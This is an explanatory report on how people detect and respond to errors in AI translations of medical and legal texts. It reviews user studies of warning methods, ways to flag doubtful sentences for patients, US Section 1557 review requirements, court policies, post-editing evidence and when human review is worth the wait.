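Before seeing any feedback, participants were right about 73.3% of the safe translations but only 50.9% of the unsafe ones, which is about chance. With the question table, these figures rose to 84.8% and 68.7%. The gap probably exists because people who see no problem tend to send the translation, which is right only if it is safe. To reject an unsafe one, they need feedback that exposes the error, and they have to notice that the error matters. Noticing can depend on a single word, as in a case one participant mentioned where the two answers differed between "mild" and "severe".

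The labels may also explain part of the gap. All five annotators agreed on the safe translations, but on average only four agreed on each unsafe one. So some of the missed errors were in translations that a bilingual annotator would also have sent.

The test probably favored the question table. The researchers chose translations with planted errors. Six of the ten unsafe ones had an altered meaning, which AskQE detects well, and only one contained an important addition, which AskQE tends to miss.

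Half the translations in the study were unsafe, while a hospital would hope for far fewer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translations are unsafe and senders respond as the participants did:

| | Unsafe translations sent | Safe translations withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 25 | 254 |
| Question table | 16 | 144 |

The table would prevent nine unsafe translations from going out and avoid 110 unnecessary reviews, but about a third of the unsafe translations would still reach readers.

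### Doctors and the clonazepam "bridge"

In an earlier experiment, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used real errors in translated medical instructions. They showed 65 doctors who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations, and asked whether they would give each translation to a patient. Then 35 of the doctors judged the same sentences again with a backtranslation, and the other 30 did so with a label from a quality estimation model.

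One instruction was for a patient with epilepsy to resume two drugs and take "1 week of clonazepam bridge". A bridge is a short course of a drug that protects the patient until longer-term treatment takes effect. Google's Chinese translation of the phrase was something like "Clonazepam-am-bridge", and bilingual doctors rated the translation of the whole sentence as life-threatening. The table shows how many doctors correctly decided to withhold this translation and three other harmful ones.

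| Instruction | Clinical risk | With backtranslation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs, with a clonazepam bridge | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The quality estimation model gave the clonazepam translation its lowest label, which means that significant parts of the meaning are missing. Six of the 30 doctors who saw the label would still have given the translation to the patient. The label didn't identify the missing parts, so the doctors couldn't tell whether the translation had left out a polite phrase or the mention of a drug.

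In other cases the label was wrong. The model labeled two of the nine translations that posed a moderate or greater risk as "consistent" with the source. It also rated both high-risk translations as keeping most of the meaning. The wording made the labels seem more precise than they were. On a scale from −1 to 1, a score above 0.101 meant "consistent", and a score below 0.072 meant the translation was missing significant parts. Mehandru and colleagues had set these thresholds using 125 sentences from medical conversations, rated by one bilingual doctor.

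Quality estimation still scored better overall. It raised the doctors' CWA from 11.2 to 19.6 (apparently out of 100), while backtranslation had no significant effect (7.9 before, 8.6 after). Doctors with quality estimation did better on the 15 adequate translations, and those with backtranslation did better on the 13 inadequate ones. CWA gives every sentence equal weight, so accepting a good translation of a routine sentence can offset sending a dangerous translation. A hospital that chose its warning by CWA alone would have picked quality estimation, even though it caught fewer of the dangerous errors.

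The researchers suggest combining the two but did not test this. Some of the improvement may also have come from reading the sentences a second time. The doctors had to assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions to the patient, which probably made them more willing to send an imperfect translation.

### When backtranslation only adds confidence

Backtranslation helped less when people had to improve a translation rather than accept or reject it. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. Software translated the messages into Czech or Estonian. Participants, who sometimes saw a backtranslation, could reword their English until they were satisfied. Native speakers later rated the final translations.

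Backtranslation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations. Confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14). One participant changed "has expired" to "out of date" in a question about an ID, and the new Czech version suggested that the ID had become obsolete.

The difference between the two tasks explains much of the contrast with the doctors. A doctor who saw a suspicious backtranslation could withhold the translation, whereas someone filling in a web form had to find better English wording without knowing how it would affect the Czech. The Czech translations also averaged about 4.2 out of 5 for quality, which left little room for improvement, while Mehandru and colleagues had deliberately chosen many sentences likely to cause errors.

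The rise in confidence is still a concern. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that extra information about a model's output can increase trust just by being there, even when it suggests the model is wrong. Backtranslation is therefore more useful for deciding to hold back a translation than for approving one.

### How warnings would have to change for readers

The participants in these three studies could all read the source, but a Spanish-speaking patient with a translated leaflet can't, and may not realize that anything needs checking.

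Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, asked students what ChatGPT's translations of earthquake instructions told them to do, before showing them the English. Of 65 Chinese speakers, 22 misunderstood an instruction not to shelter in most doorways, and 35 misunderstood advice to keep a simple list of what to do. Nobody chose "not sure" for either. Among the Spanish speakers, 35 of 48 misunderstood when drivers should "proceed cautiously", and one chose "not sure".

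The researchers had shortened the text to concentrate its problem passages, so these error rates are not typical. Some English speakers might also have misread the original. But the students had an easy way to express doubt and almost never used it, so a reader probably needs a prompt to question a translation.

Ki and colleagues describe how each kind of feedback would have to change for people who know only the language of the translation. The table applies their ideas to the invented leaflet that told a patient to keep taking apixaban when the doctor wanted it stopped.

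| Feedback | What the Spanish-speaking patient would see | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | A mark on *mantenga* ("keep up") | The patient can read the word but doesn't know what the doctor wrote |
| Model explanation | A note in Spanish that the English may mean "stop taking" | A model wrote the note, so it may also be wrong |
| Backtranslation | English text | The patient can't read it |
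| Question table | Questions and both sets of answers in Spanish | The patient sees "keep taking it" and "stop taking it" but can't tell which is right |

Highlights might help readers more than they helped senders, because readers understand the marked words. Backtranslation, which helped senders in two of the studies, would be useless to them. A second translation into Spanish could replace it, although two translations can match and both be wrong. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), a review, reports that people already compare the output of several translation tools to understand the errors in each, and suggests that software could show two translations automatically.

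#### The closest test from 2026

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested highlights on people reading a translation in a language they knew well. The 45 participants saw English translations of 16 short French recordings, each with a multiple-choice question, and chose which sentences to send for professional retranslation. A language model then answered each question from the final text. Participants earned points when the model answered correctly but lost some for each sentence they sent.

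One group had no help, another saw a transcript of the French, and a third saw suspect English words highlighted. The last two columns cover the 13 people with only basic French.

| Help | Correct answers | Score | Correct answers, basic French | Score, basic French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 | 63.8% | 39.6 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 | 60.9% | 34.0 |
| Highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 | 68.8% | 41.8 |

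Highlights produced the most correct answers but the lowest overall score, because participants often sent back any highlighted sentence. Han and colleagues see this as over-reliance. For a patient reading a drug instruction, avoiding an error may justify an unnecessary check, if someone is available to do it.

The participants with basic French most resemble patients who can't read the source, and among them highlights did best on both measures. But only four of them saw highlights, so the result could easily be due to chance. The highlights were also probably better than a hospital could produce, because the software used a correct English version of each recording to find the errors. Since a model answered the questions, the study doesn't show what the participants themselves understood.

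Han and colleagues leave it to future work to support people who don't know the source language at all. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that tests warnings with such readers.

#### Simplifications and summaries

Readers of a simplified text may be able to see the source in their own language, so software could link each flag to the original passage. This may not help if the original is difficult. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people source texts beside translations that were either easier to read or more faithful. Participants rated the faithful versions higher for simple stories, but had no reliable preference for complex literary and philosophical prose, even with the source on the screen.

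The participants gave only an overall rating, and nobody pointed out the differences to them. A flag that quoted the relevant source sentence might work better, but it would be little help to a tenant who couldn't understand "within 14 days of service" in the original notice.

Evidence on warnings for summaries is even thinner. Bedi and colleagues tried their flags for omitted content with three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper. One of them rewrote most of the summaries from scratch and so used the flags less. The researchers didn't record whether the clinicians accepted each flag, and no clinician scored the edited summaries, so the trial can't show whether the flags improved the summaries.

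### What a reader can do with a flag

Xiao and colleagues concluded that people who can't check a translation often don't know what to do except rely on it, so a warning for readers should include an action they can take. "This leaflet was translated by AI" includes no action and doesn't distinguish the dangerous sentence from the correct ones. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people trusted health information more when its label named a human source than when it named AI. If translations have a similar effect, a general label could make patients doubt correct instructions without helping them find the wrong one.

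A confidence score is not much clearer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, found that people had different and sometimes contradictory ideas of what "confidence" meant. High confidence in a wrong answer also damaged trust more than low confidence in a right one. A patient who saw "80% confident" might think it described the treatment's chance of success. It is safer to name the problem in plain words, as in this invented flag, which the patient would receive in Spanish:

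> We are not sure that this sentence matches your doctor's instructions. Before your procedure, call Ana Ruiz, a nurse who speaks Spanish. Ask her: "Should I stop taking apixaban after the procedure, or keep taking it?"

#### Asking a named person

This is the best option for an instruction that could cause harm, because the nurse can read the doctor's original and settle the question. The flag gives the patient a question to ask, so they don't have to explain a translation problem. It also sets a deadline, which matters because after the procedure, a patient waiting for an answer is already either taking the drug or not, and either could be dangerous.

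The nurse can then use teach-back to check that the patient has understood. But a patient who can't get through on the phone may give up and follow the leaflet despite the flag.

#### Seeing both readings

Showing two possible meanings makes the problem clear and takes little effort. It works well if the reader knows enough to choose between them. A hotel guest can tell whether "the second bed" in a message means the extra bed they requested. The patient doesn't know enough about apixaban to do this and might choose the more convenient meaning, or the one that matches a friend's experience.

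Deng and colleagues mention lab studies in which extra information, such as a second translation, made people feel they understood a message better. It is unclear whether their understanding improved. When a medical instruction has two possible readings, it is therefore more useful to ask the nurse which one is meant than to let the patient choose.

#### Keeping the original term

A translation can include the original wording in brackets, so the patient can show it to a pharmacist or a bilingual relative. This works well for drug names and technical terms. A pharmacist who saw "clonazepam bridge" beside the garbled Chinese could probably work out what the doctor meant.

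Attaching the original word to its translation works less well for ordinary words. A patient who looked up "hold" in a dictionary could find *mantener* and conclude that the translation was right. This method also can't help with an omission, because the translation has no word to attach the original to. If the software detects that the warning about bleeding is missing, the sender should put it back before the patient gets the leaflet.

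#### Testing flags with readers

A hospital can test these options with the same before-and-after design, but it should ask readers what they would do, not whether the translation seems good. It also has to count asking for help as a separate answer, because asking about a wrong instruction is a success, while asking about a correct one leads to an unnecessary phone call. CWA scores every decision as right or wrong, so it can't show this difference.

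The test should include errors that the software doesn't flag. If a leaflet has one flagged sentence, the patient may assume that the hospital has checked all the others. A flag that prompts a call about apixaban could then make the patient less likely to question a wrong dose two lines below.

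## Deciding when a person must review the rewrite

If a doubtful passage is only flagged, the reader has to resolve the doubt. For some documents, a qualified person should resolve it before the reader gets the text. A hospital or court has to choose those documents in advance, by type and language, because a nurse discharging a patient has no time to decide whether a document needs review.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Invented example |
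|---|---|---|
| Release the rewrite | An error would do little harm, and experts have tested the model on this language and type of document | A Spanish notice about hospital parking |
| Release it with flags | The same, but a passage is doubtful and the reader can easily ask about it | A Spanish packing list for a hospital stay |
| Have a qualified person review it first | An error could injure someone or cost them a right | Spanish discharge instructions |
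| Don't use a model | An error could do serious harm, and nobody qualified can check the text | A surgical consent form in a language for which the hospital has no reviewer |

Let $p$ be the chance that a document contains a harmful error that nobody would correct in time, $c$ the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, $H$ the harm one of them does, and $D$ the harm caused by waiting for the review. Review is worth the wait if:

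$$p \times c \times H > D$$

Nobody can measure every term in the formula precisely, but it shows why a single policy for all documents works badly. The chance of an error depends on the language and the type of document. The harm depends partly on whether someone can correct the mistake, since a clinic can phone about a wrong date but can't undo a double dose.

Slator's *Research Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal to match the amount of testing to the risk. An AI translation would pass only if patients who read it could identify safe behavior about as well as patients who read a certified human translation.

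### The US rule for health care

Federal law already requires review of many medical translations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans several kinds of discrimination in health care, including discrimination by national origin. Its regulations protect patients with limited English. The text is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (the eCFR is the government's online Code of Federal Regulations). A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of these conditions applies:

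- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

"Take 5 mg twice daily" is simple English, but it needs review because accuracy is essential. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, the lawyer Nguyen (2026) concludes that many health care documents probably meet at least one condition for review.

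The rule applies to organizations that receive money from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to the department itself and to the insurance exchanges set up under the Act, so it covers most hospitals and many insurers, pharmacies and nursing homes. It doesn't cover English simplifications or summaries. For those, the best reviewer is usually the doctor who wrote the source.

eCFR's *Definitions* describes machine translation by what it does, which is to translate text automatically and instantly, so a chatbot used for translation appears to count. A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages. The translator must also be accurate and impartial, know any specialized vocabulary, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. The definition doesn't name a particular exam or certificate.

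A bilingual nurse does not automatically qualify as a reviewer. The regulations define "qualified bilingual/multilingual staff" by their ability to help patients orally, and someone who speaks Somali well may never have written a medical text in it. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' guidance letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) adds that employees' own claims of proficiency are not enough.

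In an emergency, the letter also allows an ambulance crew with no other language help to use machine translation while someone looks for an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the output as soon as practicable. If a translated text doesn't require review, the hospital should warn patients that it may contain errors. This warning is official advice rather than a new legal duty, because the letter doesn't bind the public. Earlier in 2024, according to Nguyen, HHS had declined to require either review of every machine translation or notice to patients.

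#### Status in late 2026

The review requirement was in the official text on 20 July 2026, and no later amendment appears to have been reported by late November. A federal court struck down parts of the regulations in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. In June 2026 HHS confirmed that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination.

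Separately, in July 2026 HHS ended liability under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, for policies that have unequal effects without any intent to discriminate. LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The duty to review machine translations remains, but people have lost one way to pursue complaints about unequal effects.

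The rule does not cover how to organize the review. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* reports that researchers from Harvard and Stanford found no detailed federal or professional guidance on running AI translation in hospitals.

### Courts, immigration papers and patient messages

The Judicial Council of California (2024), which sets policy for the state's courts, advises against relying on machine translation alone for its own information and materials. If nothing else is available and machine translation would give adequate access, users must get a clear warning, in their main language, about the lack of quality control. A qualified translation provider must translate the warning.

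The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gives stricter advice to courts across the country. It recommends that they never use machine translation at court events or to convey legal or procedural information, though they may use it for drafts that professional translators review.

US immigration courts require a person to take responsibility for each translation. eCFR's *Translation of documents* requires anyone who submits a foreign-language document to include an English translation and a signed certification from the translator, stating that they are competent and that the translation is true and accurate to the best of their abilities. The rule doesn't mention machine translation, so a translator could presumably start from a model's draft, but someone competent still has to sign. The judge also knows from the signature whom to question, whereas the UK asylum tribunal learned of ChatGPT's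 role only by asking the witness. However, the rule protects the judge who reads the evidence and doesn't require anyone to check a translation that an immigrant relies on.

Some states require disclosure instead of review for AI-written messages to patients. Nguyen reports that California's AB 3030 requires AI communications that no human has reviewed to carry a disclaimer, and that a Texas law requires disclosure when AI is used in connection with health services or treatment. A California hospital covered by Section 1557 still has to follow the federal rule, so a disclaimer would not let it send an unreviewed Somali message about a dose. AB 1242, a California bill pending in the state senate in May 2026, would exclude unreviewed AI from the state's definition of a qualified translator.

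### How well post-editing works

A reviewer can post-edit a machine translation, meaning they correct it instead of starting again. Brewster and colleagues tested post-editing in the study that found GPT-4o weak in Armenian and Somali. For each of the 20 discharge instructions, one professional linguist corrected GPT-4o's version and another translated the English from scratch.

The raters were 12 linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers. None of them knew how each version had been produced. All three groups scored meaning, severity and overall quality, while only the linguists scored adequacy and fluency. The overall ratings below combine the three groups' scores.

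| Language | Overall quality of post-edited version, compared with professional | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Higher | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Average | | 7.1 | 16.8 |

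Post-editing raised the Armenian score from 2.4 to 3.9 out of 5, above the 3.6 for professional translation. Across all languages, raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional version 28.4%. The time saved also helps where translators are scarce. At these speeds, a linguist could finish about eight texts an hour instead of three or four, though the texts averaged only 75 words.

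The Somali result is less reassuring than it looks in the table. The linguists rated the post-edited Somali below the professional version for adequacy and fluency, and the raters as a whole chose the professional version slightly more often (42.5% against 38.3%). GPT-4o's Somali was poor, yet correcting it took less than four minutes per text, while correcting its Armenian took more than 11 minutes. The Somali editor may have accepted too much of the draft. This can't be confirmed from the study, but a hospital should be suspicious of very fast reviews in a language the model translates badly.

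The study is good evidence that post-editing can match professional translation on average, but 20 source texts are too few to establish how often a reviewed letter is still dangerous.

### The case against reviewing everything

Patients often need instructions sooner than a translation service can supply them. Brewster and colleagues cite evidence that these services often take several days, and that hospitals frequently provide written materials only in English. Without an unreviewed translation, many patients would therefore be left with instructions they can't read.

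CRLA's *Language Access Advocates’ Comments* (2026), a letter from California advocates, describes a Spanish-speaking woman who could not get information about her eviction case from the court because it had no Spanish-speaking staff or interpreters to help her, and its signs and recorded phone messages were only in English. The letter also reports that at least 32 county courts used machine translation for services outside the courtroom at some point between about 2020 and 2026.

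Shortages make it even harder to have a person review every rewrite. Florencia Russ, a certified translator quoted by Thomson Reuters, says there are too few translators and interpreters, especially for less common languages and in rural areas. In health care, according to Kokorelias and colleagues, clinicians try AI tools because interpreters are scarce, delayed or costly. If staff can't follow a review rule, they may use a translation app without telling anyone.

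Much of the reviewers' work may also be unnecessary. NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation* describes how the Superior Court in Orange County, California, customized Microsoft's Azure translator and hired certified translators and interpreters. In a trial that ended in April 2025, certified professionals checked 113 translated sections in Spanish and Vietnamese. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* reports that 80% of the Spanish needed no changes and 17% needed only minor corrections. But nobody knew which sections were fine until someone had read them. Flags could narrow the search, but only if the court had tested the flagging threshold on the same language and type of document.

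These are good reasons to exempt low-risk texts. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automated translation may be acceptable for tasks such as scheduling appointments, in languages where the model meets a strict standard. The case for skipping review is weaker when the text gives a dose. The professionals in the study took 17 minutes to translate a text, not counting administration and time in the queue, so other steps must cause most of a wait of several days. A hospital could shorten the wait by keeping reviewers on call.

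### Who bears the cost of skipping review

AI models often translate worst into the languages for which reviewers are hardest to find. A hospital can usually find a Spanish reviewer, and unreviewed output is safest in Spanish. A Somali reviewer may be much harder to find, and nearly every set of AI-translated Somali instructions in the Seattle study contained an error that could affect care. The argument that an imperfect translation is better than none is most tempting when reviewers are scarce, but exempting languages without reviewers would give the worst translations to the patients with the fewest ways to check them.

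A wrong translation can also be worse than leaving the page in English, because a patient who can't read the page at least knows to ask for help. Kokorelias and colleagues report that even imperfect AI interpretation often reassures patients, but that reassurance does harm if the instruction is wrong.

The California advocates asked the Judicial Council to suspend automated translations even though they know how little help some litigants get. LAFLA, a legal aid group in Los Angeles, warns that mistranslations can cause people to miss court dates and filing deadlines. In its announcement, the director of CRLA's Indigenous Justice Program calls for safeguards such as qualified human review. Suspending the tools would help people like the woman in the eviction case only if the court also paid for interpreters and translators.

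### Two routing decisions

In this invented example, a hospital has two texts to send on the same afternoon:

> Spanish letter: Your appointment is on Tuesday, January 12, at 9:30 a.m. Please bring your insurance card.

> Somali message: Starting tonight, take 2 mg of warfarin instead of 5 mg.

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and too much can cause serious bleeding. The hospital has tested its model on both types of text.

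| | Spanish appointment letter | Somali medication change |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | A missed routine appointment | Serious bleeding |
| Texts with a harmful error | 1% | 20% |
| Chance to correct it | A Spanish-speaking clerk phones the day before and corrects four in five | None before tonight's dose |
| Wait for a reviewer | Two days | Until tomorrow |
| Decision | Release, with a warning and a phone number | An interpreter phones tonight, and a reviewed translation follows |

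The chance of an uncorrected error is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%, for the Spanish letter and 20% for the Somali message. This hundredfold difference doesn't account for how much worse a bleed is than a missed checkup.

If the hospital sends 5,000 such Spanish letters a year, 50 will contain an error and about ten patients will miss an appointment. Reviewing every letter, at nine minutes a letter, would take 750 hours a year, or 75 hours for each missed appointment prevented. The Spanish reviewers could spend that time on discharge instructions instead. They can't review Somali translations, but the hospital could use part of the money saved on reviewing letters to hire someone who can.

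The hospital's lawyer should still confirm that the letter meets none of the three conditions for mandatory review. A letter about the start of chemotherapy might meet one, since a patient who went on the wrong day could lose access to urgent treatment. If the clinic adds "skip your insulin that morning", the letter gives a medical instruction and needs review.

Section 1557 requires review of the Somali message because accuracy is essential. But waiting for the reviewer would also be dangerous, because the patient would take 5 mg tonight. A qualified interpreter can phone before the evening dose, explain the change and ask the patient to repeat it. The translator then reviews the written version the next day.

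The hospital can't ask the patient's 15-year-old son to explain the message instead. The regulations allow a child to interpret only in an emergency with an imminent threat to someone's safety, and only until the hospital finds a qualified interpreter.
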